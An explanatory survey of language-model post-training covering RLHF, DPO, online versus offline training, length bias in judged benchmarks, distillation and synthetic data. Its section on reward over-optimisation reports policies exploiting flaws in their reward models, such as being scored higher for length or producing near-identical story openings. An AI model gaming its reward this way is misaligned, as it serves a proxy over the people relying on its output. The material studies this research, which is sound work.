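"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" mixed ordinary pre-training updates into the reinforcement learning to counter the drops in test scores it caused. This made the drops smaller on every test without making labellers like the answers less, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. A stronger KL penalty worked less well, because it lowered the reward considerably and the reading scores never fully recovered.

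In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported a different pattern after applying RLHF to models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The small models got worse at standard language tests. The two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, got better when the prompt contained no solved examples and did about as well as before when it contained some. RLHF had apparently taught the large models to do the tests without examples, which fits the exam results for GPT-4.

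Model size cannot fully explain the difference between the two laboratories' results, since OpenAI saw performance drop in a family of models of up to 175 billion parameters. The drop also depends on the training data and on which abilities the tests measure.

### Over-optimising the reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy exploits flaws in its reward model. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used the gold model to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then trained policies against the smaller models and tracked the policies' scores from the gold model.

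The small model's score kept climbing, but the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d × (a − b × ln d)

where a and b are fitted constants. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the score is b × d. If a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak comes at d = 2.7, a KL divergence of 7.4, and the gain is 1.36. By d = 7.4 the gain has vanished, and with more training the policy becomes worse than it was at the start.

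Larger reward models had a smaller b and almost the same a. In this example, reducing b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak to d = 4.5 and raises the gain to 1.79, so a better reward model allows both longer training and a better result.

Gao and colleagues also studied best-of-n sampling, in which the policy stays fixed and the reward model picks the best of n answers. For this method, the curve was d × (a − b × d). They chose this form using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

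Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any that the reward model saw in training. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep giving higher scores for length even when the extra text no longer helps. One remedy is to collect new comparisons on the current policy's answers during training. In their experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. The gold score at any given distance from the starting policy was no higher with the penalty than without it, though they warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

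*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimization curve from reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. Experiments that use a gold model in place of human judges probably understate overoptimization, because they leave out the errors of people, who sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right.

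### More data and larger reward models

Pre-training improves predictably as developers add parameters and text. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) asked whether the same is true of RLHF. They trained more than 20 models, with policies from 9 billion to 200 billion parameters. Their reward models learned from people's preferences and, for mathematics and code, from labels of right and wrong answers. The table shows some results for the 9-billion-parameter policy.

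| Training | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench (coding) | GSM8K (school maths) | MMLU | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT only | 48.2 | 27.8 | 21.0 | 85.3 | 71.4 | 50.7 |
| PPO, 9B reward model, 4 answers per prompt | 51.4 | 30.1 | 24.0 | 85.0 | 71.0 | 52.3 |
| PPO, 32B reward model, 4 answers per prompt | 53.5 | 32.6 | 24.3 | 86.5 | 70.4 | 53.5 |
| PPO, 32B reward model, 16 answers per prompt | 53.3 | 33.0 | 25.0 | 87.2 | 69.4 | 53.6 |

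The larger reward model added about a point, and four times as many answers per prompt added almost nothing. More training prompts did not help much either. As the policy trained on a set of over 200,000 prompts, its reward kept rising, but its test scores levelled off early. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that adding more newly collected prompts made the results noticeably worse, and suggests that good prompts are scarce.

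Larger policies also gained less. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tests fell from 4.4 points for the smallest policy to 1.9 for the largest. Gao and colleagues had seen the same tendency in two sizes of GPT-3. Hou and colleagues conclude that RLHF scales less efficiently than pre-training. This is less certain for the larger policies, because stronger models start with higher scores. If ten times the pre-training compute also adds fewer points at that level, the largest policy's 1.9-point gain could take as much pre-training compute to match as the smallest policy's 4.4-point gain.

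Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer a theory of why the returns diminish. They treat RLHF as picking the best of many random draws from a bell curve. The best of n draws lies further above the average as n grows, but only in proportion to the square root of ln n when n is large. From this they derive that the gain in true reward grows roughly as

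√( min( ln M, K ) )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy may use. Whichever is smaller sets the limit. With few comparisons, moving further from the reference model brings no more true reward and risks over-optimisation. With a small K, extra comparisons go to waste. Ten times as many comparisons justify raising K by only about 2.3.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The square root of ln M rises by only 40% over that 500-fold range. For the smallest reward model, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable reward. Growth in proportion to ln M explained 99.0%, and growth in proportion to M only 57%. The returns to more comparisons therefore seem to diminish sharply, whichever logarithmic formula is right. However, the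 researchers selected and reweighted answers from a fixed model, and have yet to test the formula on policies trained with reinforcement learning or with human judges.

Reward models improve with scale. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) found that their loss falls predictably with more parameters and compute, much as pre-training loss does. In *CodeScaler* (2026), policies trained with reward models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters averaged 35.4%, 37.2% and 38.6% on coding benchmarks.

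But the reward model that best predicts preferences isn't always the best one to train with. *CodeScaler* also tested two older reward models, which scored 81.5% and 72.2% on RM-Bench, a test of reward models. The policy trained with the lower-scoring reward model did better at coding, scoring 33.2% compared with 29.3% for the other policy.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in creative writing. Its reward models were language-model judges that compared two stories and picked the better one, either immediately or after writing out some reasoning. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes served as the gold standard. The reasoning judges agreed with it more often on a fixed set of stories, but the judges that answered immediately trained better policies in seven of eight matched tests. One reasoning judge also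 trained a better policy at 79.2% accuracy than it did after further training raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

Making the judge larger than the policy still improved the policy's rating. A policy with 4 billion parameters reached a peak Elo rating (the kind used in chess) of 1,488 with a judge of its own size and 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter judge. An 8-billion-parameter policy with the smaller judge reached 1,736, so in this experiment a much larger judge made up for nearly all the difference between the two policies. However, the ratings come from the gold model, not readers. When a different model compared the two kinds of policy, they nearly tied. In one run, 94% of the stories from the best-rated policy began with the same line, which few readers would consider good writing.

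### The superficial alignment hypothesis

InstructGPT's large gains in preference and GPT-4's flat exam scores suggest that post-training mostly changes how a model presents what it already knows. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, turned this idea into the superficial alignment hypothesis:

1. A model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training.
2. Alignment teaches it which formats to use when it talks to users.
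3. It follows that a fairly small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested whether a small set of examples is enough by fine-tuning a base model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens in all, without reinforcement learning. People compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. LIMA also beat a version of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 lower-quality examples.

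This is good evidence that a strong base model needs few examples to become a decent chatbot. It is weaker evidence that capabilities come almost entirely from pre-training, because most of the prompts were requests for things like advice or short pieces of writing. The base model may already have the abilities these requests require, in which case 1,000 examples would be enough even if post-training could teach other abilities.

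Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tasks with definite answers. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on increasing numbers of examples in mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. Scores rose roughly as a power of the number of examples, up to the full size of each training set. In mathematics and multi-step questions, formatting errors nearly stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling.

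They also compared two versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The version trained on the 1,000 LIMA examples scored 14.7% on GSM8K, while the version trained on 1,000 maths problems scored 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o judged their answers to the same maths questions, it preferred the LIMA version 84% of the time and the more accurate version less than 1% of the time. A model can therefore win a preference test by a wide margin while getting most of its answers wrong, at least when another model is the judge.

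These results are evidence against the claim that a few examples are enough for every task, but weaker evidence against the claim that capabilities come from pre-training. The models were trained on the same kind of problem they were tested on, so part of the gain may come from the task familiarity that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues warned about. Base models that started ahead stayed ahead, and larger ones gained more from extra examples, as one would expect if fine-tuning builds on pre-training. However, the claim about knowledge looks too strong, because Raghavendra and colleagues found that suitable post-training made a model much better at absorbing and using facts from after its pre-training.

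Part of the disagreement comes from the vagueness of "learnt in pre-training". Vergara-Browne and colleagues instead estimate the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the model. The program might contain a prompt, some training examples or a compressed change to the model's parameters. They studied mathematics, translation and instruction following. Pre-training made strong performance possible, but often only with a program of megabytes or even gigabytes. After post-training, less than a kilobyte was enough. On this account, post-training makes existing abilities far easier to use, which matters a great deal in practice. A short program shows that an ability is easy to draw out of a particular model, but it cannot rule out that longer or different training would add a new one. The later dispute over reinforcement learning with checkable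 answers is about whether such training does so.

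## Direct preference optimisation

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO to optimise the RLHF objective with an ordinary loss on a fixed set of comparisons.

### From the RLHF objective to a loss on pairs

The derivation starts from the formula for the best possible policy, now written out in full:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the rescaling factor, the sum of π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) over every possible answer. Nobody can compute it exactly for a real language model, because there are far too many possible answers. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

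r(x, y) = β ln( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β ln Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β ln Z(x), so it cancels:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( β ln( π*(A|x) / π_ref(A|x) ) − β ln( π*(B|x) / π_ref(B|x) ) )

Developers can now look directly for the policy that best predicts the labellers' choices. If y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one, the loss for a pair is

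−ln σ( β ln( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β ln( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

This is the loss for training a reward model, with β ln( π / π_ref ) in place of the score. Rafailov and colleagues call that quantity the implicit reward. The expression inside σ is the margin, which is the implicit reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one.

To see what one training step does, take a toy model that can give only three answers. Its parameters are three scores, one per answer, and the probability of an answer is proportional to e^score. A labeller prefers A to B. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so the margin is 0 and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.693. The step raises A's score and lowers B's by

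step size × β × σ(−margin)

With β = 0.1 and a step size of 10 (unrealistically large, to make the change visible), this comes to 10 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

| Answer | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (preferred) | 20% | +0.5 | 32.6% |
| B (rejected) | 30% | −0.5 | 18.0% |
| C | 50% | 0 | 49.4% |

The margin is now 0.1 and the loss is 0.644. The next step on this pair will be slightly smaller, because the weighting factor, σ(−0.1), is 0.475. This factor shrinks towards 0 as the policy separates the two answers, and approaches 1 when the policy strongly favours the wrong one. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

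DPO needs two networks, the policy and the reference model, while PPO needs four. It also avoids generating answers during training, which is slow. In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO beat PPO at controlling the sentiment of a text and did at least as well in summarisation and short dialogues.

With DPO, developers give up training on fresh answers from the current policy. RLHF scores the policy's latest answers and applies a KL penalty to them, even if they resemble nothing in the comparisons. DPO's loss includes only the answers in its dataset. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal example. A reference model gives each of two answers half the time and never gives a third, and the only comparison favours the first answer over the second. DPO's loss reaches its minimum whenever the second answer has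 probability zero, so a policy that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time has the same loss as one that always gives the first. The RLHF objective rules out the former policy because the third answer would incur an infinite KL penalty. Real models never assign a probability of exactly zero, but DPO's loss still does not determine where the rest of the probability goes.

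### Where the probability goes

Because the loss depends on a difference, it can fall while both answers become less likely. If the preferred answer becomes 10 times less likely and the rejected one 100 times less likely, the margin between them grows and the loss falls.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. Training a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" reduced the probability of "Yes" from 99% to 3%, but this was harmless because the probability went to variants such as lower-case "yes".

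This happens because a real model has no separate score for each answer. It computes all the scores from shared internal numbers, so the scores of words with related meanings move together. If a model places words on a single line, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2, and a training step changes each word's score in proportion to its position, then favoring "No" over "Never" requires a step in the positive direction, which helps "Yes" most. If the three words start at 4%, 90% and 6%, a step of size 1 takes them to 24%, 74% and 2%. The loss has improved, because "No" is now about 41 times as likely as "Never", up from 15 times, but "Yes" is also six times as likely as before.

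Razin and colleagues also found the problem in safety training. They used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the preference pairs whose two answers had the most similar internal representations prevented the fall, and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss.

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes another way probability can end up in the wrong place, called the squeezing effect. Pushing down one answer raises the score of every other answer in proportion to that answer's current probability. If three answers have probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, and training pushes down the last with a step size of 1, the scores change by +0.90, +0.08 and −0.98, and the probabilities become 95.9%, 3.8% and 0.3%. The middle answer loses more than half its probability even though it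 was not part of any comparison. In the earlier example with A, B and C, the push in favour of A cancelled this effect. In real training, the wording of the two compared answers soon diverges, after which the pushes act on different passages of text and no longer cancel.

Ren and Sutherland tested this on models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 comparisons. As DPO went on, nearly every kind of answer they tracked became less likely, including the preferred ones. The exception was the output that was already most likely, whose total log-probability rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. This may explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training.

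Squeezing is worst when the rejected answer was already unlikely, which is common when a person or another model wrote it. Ren and Sutherland therefore ran SFT on both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO, to make the rejected ones more likely at the start. This made the model slightly worse at first, with a 47% win rate against the usual procedure when ChatGPT was the judge. After four passes of DPO, its win rate was 69%, or 60% with Claude as the judge. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports the same problem in models that also take images, and attributes it to rejected answers that are too easy. DPO's weighting reduces the effect of such answers on training, but often not enough.

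If DPO on fixed data mostly concentrates probability on responses the SFT model was already likely to produce, its gains are more likely to come from selecting among existing behaviours than from teaching new ones. Their size then depends heavily on the SFT model and on how closely the preference pairs resemble its own outputs.

### DPO against PPO

Xu and colleagues compared PPO and DPO on dialogue, safety and programming. The gap was modest in dialogue, where they used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, PPO's answers won 42% of the time and DPO's won 30%, with the rest tied. The gap was large in programming. The table shows the share of problems that Code Llama, with 34 billion parameters, solved in two sets of competition problems. The model had five attempts at each APPS problem. For each CodeContests problem, it generated 1,000 programs, and the researchers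 submitted ten that passed the public tests.

| Training | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition level | CodeContests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 38.6% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| DPO on fixed pairs | not tested | not tested | 0.0% |
| Iterated DPO | 34.2% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

In iterated DPO, the latest model writes a new batch of answers, a reward model or checking program labels them, and another round of DPO follows. In safety tests by Xu and colleagues, this raised the share of safe answers from 55.4% with plain DPO to 99.9%, about the same as with PPO, although PPO's answers were more helpful.

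These results don't show that PPO is better by default. Basic PPO solved only 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, less than half as many as the SFT model it started from. It reached 44.4% after Xu and colleagues normalised the advantages, used much larger batches and slowly updated the reference model towards the policy. Even then, the 7-billion-parameter version of Code Llama did no better on APPS with PPO than with SFT. The DPO run that scored zero was also at a disadvantage because it trained on pairs of correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, which could be very unlike the model's own.

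Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, asked how much the algorithm matters compared with the data. They started from TÜLU 2, an open SFT model with 13 billion parameters and an average score of 56.8 across their tests. Training it with DPO on 14 sets of comparisons gave averages from 51.5 to 61.0. They then trained with DPO and PPO on the same comparisons from five of the sets. PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average. It was 2.9 points higher in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness.

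The range for data is so wide partly because two of the datasets made the model markedly worse. Both came from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers vote on anonymous models' answers, and the worse one cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. Without those two, the averages still run from 56.2 to 61.0, a range about seven times the gap between the algorithms. The gains were in much the same areas throughout, with the best datasets adding more than 8 points in truthfulness and in instruction following, while scores on factual knowledge stayed within a point of one another. Increasing the reward model from 13 billion to 70 billion parameters raised PPO's average by only 0.6 points, in line with the small gains that Hou and colleagues found, although it added 5 points on school maths.

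### Online and offline training

PPO differs from DPO both in its loss and in the source of its answers. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of the source by using the same loss for online and offline training. They used IPO, a close relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two answers. Offline training used a fixed set of comparisons. In online training, the policy wrote its own pairs during training, and a preference model fitted to that set labelled them, so the online method had no extra information about people's preferences. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger "gold" model stood in for human judges.

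At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, online training generally gave a higher win rate, and its peak was higher on all four datasets. Tang and colleagues then tested possible reasons:

- **Variety of answers.** They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained offline on the result. On three of the four datasets this helped little.
- **Quality of answers.** They trained offline on pairs written by the finished online policy. The result was barely better than the SFT model.
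- **Skill at ranking.** Offline policies ranked the fixed pairs correctly 60% to 70% of the time and online policies less than half the time, yet the online policies wrote better answers.
- **Model size.** Larger policies did not close the gap.

A small amount of shuffling did no harm. Performance seems to depend on the pairs resembling what the policy would write at that point in its training, which fits Ren and Sutherland's account of why unlikely rejected answers are harmful. However, most of these experiments used policies with only 770 million parameters, and Tang and colleagues did not give the two methods equal compute.

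In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison at Meta with a more modern model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. For open-ended requests, the policy generated several answers to each prompt, and a reward model selected the best and worst as a pair. For maths, a program checked the answers, and each pair combined a correct one with an incorrect one. They varied how often they updated the answer-generating copy of the model with the latest parameters. They also tested GRPO, a variant of PPO that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt and needs no value model.

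| Training | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate, length-controlled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond the released model | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, new parameters every 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| DPO, new parameters every update | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

The first column comes from training runs on maths problems and the second from separate runs on real users' requests. The last three maths results are too close to tell apart, and updating the copy only every 100 steps did just as well (58.9%).

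These results change the 2024 conclusion about DPO. Much of its disadvantage came from stale answers, since the same loss matched reinforcement learning when the answers were recent. In the maths runs, the preferred answers also did not become much less likely. Iterated DPO's failure in programming is harder to explain this way. However, Xu and colleagues brought back some of the mismatch by using a correct program from the dataset as the preferred answer when the base model found none. Lanchantin and colleagues tested only one starting model, which had already been through Meta's post-training.

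Later work mostly agrees. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) found that online DPO beat offline DPO on all five of its measures for an image generator. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) accepts that online training may often do better but argues that offline methods are still worth developing. One reason to use them is that they need less computation. Online DPO brings back the reward model and the sampling that DPO was designed to avoid, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that it still needs no value model. Updating the copy less often recovers some of the lost efficiency, because many machines can generate answers in parallel while training continues.

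### How much of the gain is length or style

The win rates in the table come from AlpacaEval, which uses 805 instructions. A version of GPT-4 compares each answer with one from a baseline model, and its choices depend heavily on how detailed the answers are. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) tested the baseline model itself, which scores 50% by definition. Prompting it to answer in as much detail as possible raised its win rate to 64.3%, while prompting it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

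To correct for this, they predict the judge's verdicts with a formula:

P(model wins) = σ( model term + length term + instruction term )

The model term represents the quality that Dubois and colleagues want to measure, and the instruction term accounts for some requests being harder than others. The length term depends on how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, and it levels off for large differences. After fitting the formula to the verdicts, they set the length term to zero and average the predictions. The baseline model's win rate then varies only between 41.9% and 51.6% across the same three prompts. The correction also brings AlpacaEval's ranking of models closer to that of Chatbot Arena's human voters, raising the correlation from 0.94 to 0.98.

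One of the leading open models at the time was a version of Mistral trained with DPO, which also picked the best of 16 answers. Its answers were 28% longer than the baseline's, and controlling for length cut its win rate from 34.9% to 30.0%. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about a third shorter than the baseline's, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%, overtaking the Mistral model. The correction doesn't show how much of the Mistral model's improvement over its own starting point was due to length, which would require scores from before and after DPO. It also doesn't adjust for other aspects of style, such as the use of lists, and it may penalise some answers that are longer because they contain more useful material.

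Length alone cannot explain the gains that Lanchantin and colleagues measured. Their reward model favoured long answers, and the policy's answers grew longer during training, but the win rate tripled even after correction for length. Other tests of the same models gave less favourable results. With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO on users' requests raised the 8-billion-parameter model's length-controlled win rate from 32.0% to 62.8%, well above the 43.5% of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. But its accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%, while the larger model scored 67.2%. This training therefore improved the win rate more than a nearly ninefold increase in model size did, but it made the model worse at maths. A run that mixed users' requests with maths problems avoided this loss, reaching 65.6% on AlpacaEval and 57.3% on Math500.

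## Synthetic data

Synthetic data is training data that a model has written, rewritten, selected or labelled. Online DPO uses synthetic data because the policy writes the answers it then learns from. A model that imitates a random sample of its own output learns nothing on average, so any improvement has to come from another source of information.

| Use | What the model produces | Where the new information comes from |
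| --- | --- | --- |
| Distillation | Answers for another model to imitate | The teacher model |
| Self-training with a filter | Many attempts at a problem, of which developers keep the correct ones | The checker |
| Rephrasing | New versions of existing documents | The source text |
| AI feedback | Judgements about which answer is better | Written principles, as the judging model understands them |

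### Distillation

In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher, usually a stronger model. The simplest form is SFT on the teacher's answers, which can include methods the student would almost never find by itself.

The best-known test comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had trained its R1 model with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company fine-tuned smaller open models on 800,000 examples generated with R1, without applying reinforcement learning to those models. To see whether a smaller model could do as well without learning from R1, DeepSeek also ran reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps on Qwen2.5 32B, one of the base models it had fine-tuned.

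| Test | Reinforcement learning on the 32B model | Distillation from R1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024, one answer | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 60.0% | 83.3% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% |

On AIME, a single answer from the distilled model was more reliable than a vote among 64 answers from the other model. But DeepSeek did not give the two methods equal compute, and the comparison leaves out the compute used to train R1. The distilled model also scored lower than its teacher, R1, which scored 79.8% on AIME. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

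Distillation can need very little data. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) used only 920 examples, R1's answers to the AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, and got better results than reinforcement learning on the same base model. Distillation may also enable the student to solve problems it could not solve before. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), the pass@k of a distilled 7-billion-parameter model stayed well above its base model's even when both had many tries.

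A common objection is that student models learn the teacher's style more than its ability. Gudibande and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the models' answers to be about as good as ChatGPT's. On more targeted tests, the fine-tuned models closed little or none of the gap between their base model and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training examples covered heavily.

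R1's students improved on problems with definite answers, so style can't explain their gains. Their training examples also contained long passages of reasoning, which show how to reach an answer as well as how to present it. Still, the gains were uneven. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, learned enough competition mathematics to outscore OpenAI's much more general GPT-4o on AIME, 28.9% to 9.3%. But it scored lower than GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions, 33.8% to 49.9%, and on LiveCodeBench, 16.9% to 32.9%.

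In a newer form of distillation, called on-policy distillation, the student generates the answers and the teacher computes its own probabilities for each token. Training reduces the KL divergence between the student's probabilities and the teacher's. The penalty in RLHF uses the same quantity, with the reference model in place of the teacher. The student gets feedback on every token of text it generated itself.

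Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO*, found that on-policy distillation (OPD) from a separate, ready-made teacher usually isn't more efficient than GRPO, which gives a single reward per answer. They compared the two at equal training compute, using Qwen3 students of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. On code, a 4-billion-parameter student reached 46.4% with GRPO. Distilled from a 32-billion-parameter teacher, it peaked at 28.7%, after more than 100 times as much compute.

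Part of the extra compute goes to running the teacher. GRPO takes about 10 operations per student parameter for each token the student writes, and distillation adds 2 per teacher parameter. For this pair, that is 104 billion operations per token instead of 40 billion. The students' answers also grew longer until they hit the length limit. Even when the training problems were maths problems that the student had failed 32 times out of 32 and the teacher usually solved, GRPO ended up ahead on similar problems. But with one answer per prompt instead of eight, distillation beat GRPO on mathematics, though not on code.

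These results seem to contradict DeepSeek's, but the experiments differ. DeepSeek trained its students to imitate text that the teacher had written, and did not equalise the compute. The base models may also matter. DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, whereas Liu's students came from the Qwen3 family, whose pre-training had included trillions of tokens rich in science, code and reasoning. If such a base model already gives good answers some of the time, it needs a teacher less.

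### Learning from its own correct answers

Developers can also let a model attempt many problems and then fine-tune it on only its correct answers, which is called rejection sampling. Suppose a toy model, whose answer probabilities are proportional to e^score as in the DPO example, solves a problem 20% of the time. One training step on the correct answer, with a step size of 1, raises that answer's score by 1 minus its probability, or 0.8, and lowers each other answer's score by that other answer's own probability.

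| Answer | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 20% | +0.8 | 45.9% |
| First wrong answer | 50% | −0.5 | 31.2% |
| Second wrong answer | 30% | −0.3 | 22.9% |

Without the filter, the three answers would appear in the training data 20%, 50% and 30% of the time. Those shares match the model's own probabilities, so the changes in score would average out to zero. The whole improvement comes from knowing which answers to throw away. As in reinforcement learning, the model learns nothing from a problem it never solves.

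In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied this kind of filtering to reasoning. They showed GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, a few worked examples and had it write out its reasoning for thousands of questions. They kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated the process, using the improved model to write the reasoning. The resulting model scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. This was 12.5 points higher than GPT-J fine-tuned to answer directly, and about the same as a fine-tuned model 30 times larger, which scored 73.0%.

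The loop stalled once the model stopped solving new problems. To restart it, Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and removed the hint before training. The model could then learn even from problems it had failed to solve. But a model that is given the answer may invent bad reasoning to reach it. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) left the hints out after early tests produced many such cases.

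Singh's team at Google DeepMind used larger PaLM 2 models. For each problem in MATH, they sampled 32 solutions and kept at most 10 correct ones. Without that limit, easy problems would dominate the training data, since a problem the model solves 90% of the time yields about 29 correct solutions and one it solves 20% of the time yields about 6. Accuracy on MATH rose by 5.9 points for a smaller model and 6.3 for the largest. On introductory APPS coding problems, the gains were 5.6 and 6.4.

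The models learned more from their own solutions than from human ones. This held even when Singh and colleagues used the same 5,000 or so questions with one solution each, so quantity alone does not explain the advantage. They suggest that a model's own solutions are closer to what it would normally write, which fits the evidence that DPO works best on recent answers from the model being trained.

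More rounds helped little. On APPS, a second round lowered the test score while accuracy on the training problems kept rising, a sign of overfitting to a set of only 2,342 problems. On MATH, three rounds reached 41.9%, compared with 40.3% for one round with three times as many solutions. A smaller PaLM 2 model improved more when trained on the largest model's solutions than on its own, probably because the largest model had solved more of the questions.

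### Labels from a model

Many qualities can't be checked against a correct answer. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) replaced human labels for harmlessness with a short list of written principles. The model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer against one of the principles, and rewrote it. Bai and colleagues then used SFT to train the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle. They trained a reward model on these choices and used it for reinforcement learning, as in RLHF. People still labelled answers for helpfulness.

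Training on such labels is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). It can work even when the judge is no stronger than the policy, because recognising a better answer is often easier than writing one. A few sentences of principles can't settle every case, so much of the information in the labels comes from what the judge learned about words like "harmful" in earlier training.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google tested the method on summarisation in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). People preferred the RLAIF model's summaries to the SFT model's 71% of the time, and the RLHF model's 73% of the time. For this task, model labels were about as good as human ones. They can be much worse where the judge makes mistakes, as when GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-trained model's mostly wrong maths answers to those of a more accurate model.

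### Rewriting the pre-training text

Good web text is limited, so developers have models rewrite documents, for example as encyclopedia articles or questions and answers. Most of the facts come from the source document. The model makes the wording clearer and the format more useful, but it sometimes introduces errors.

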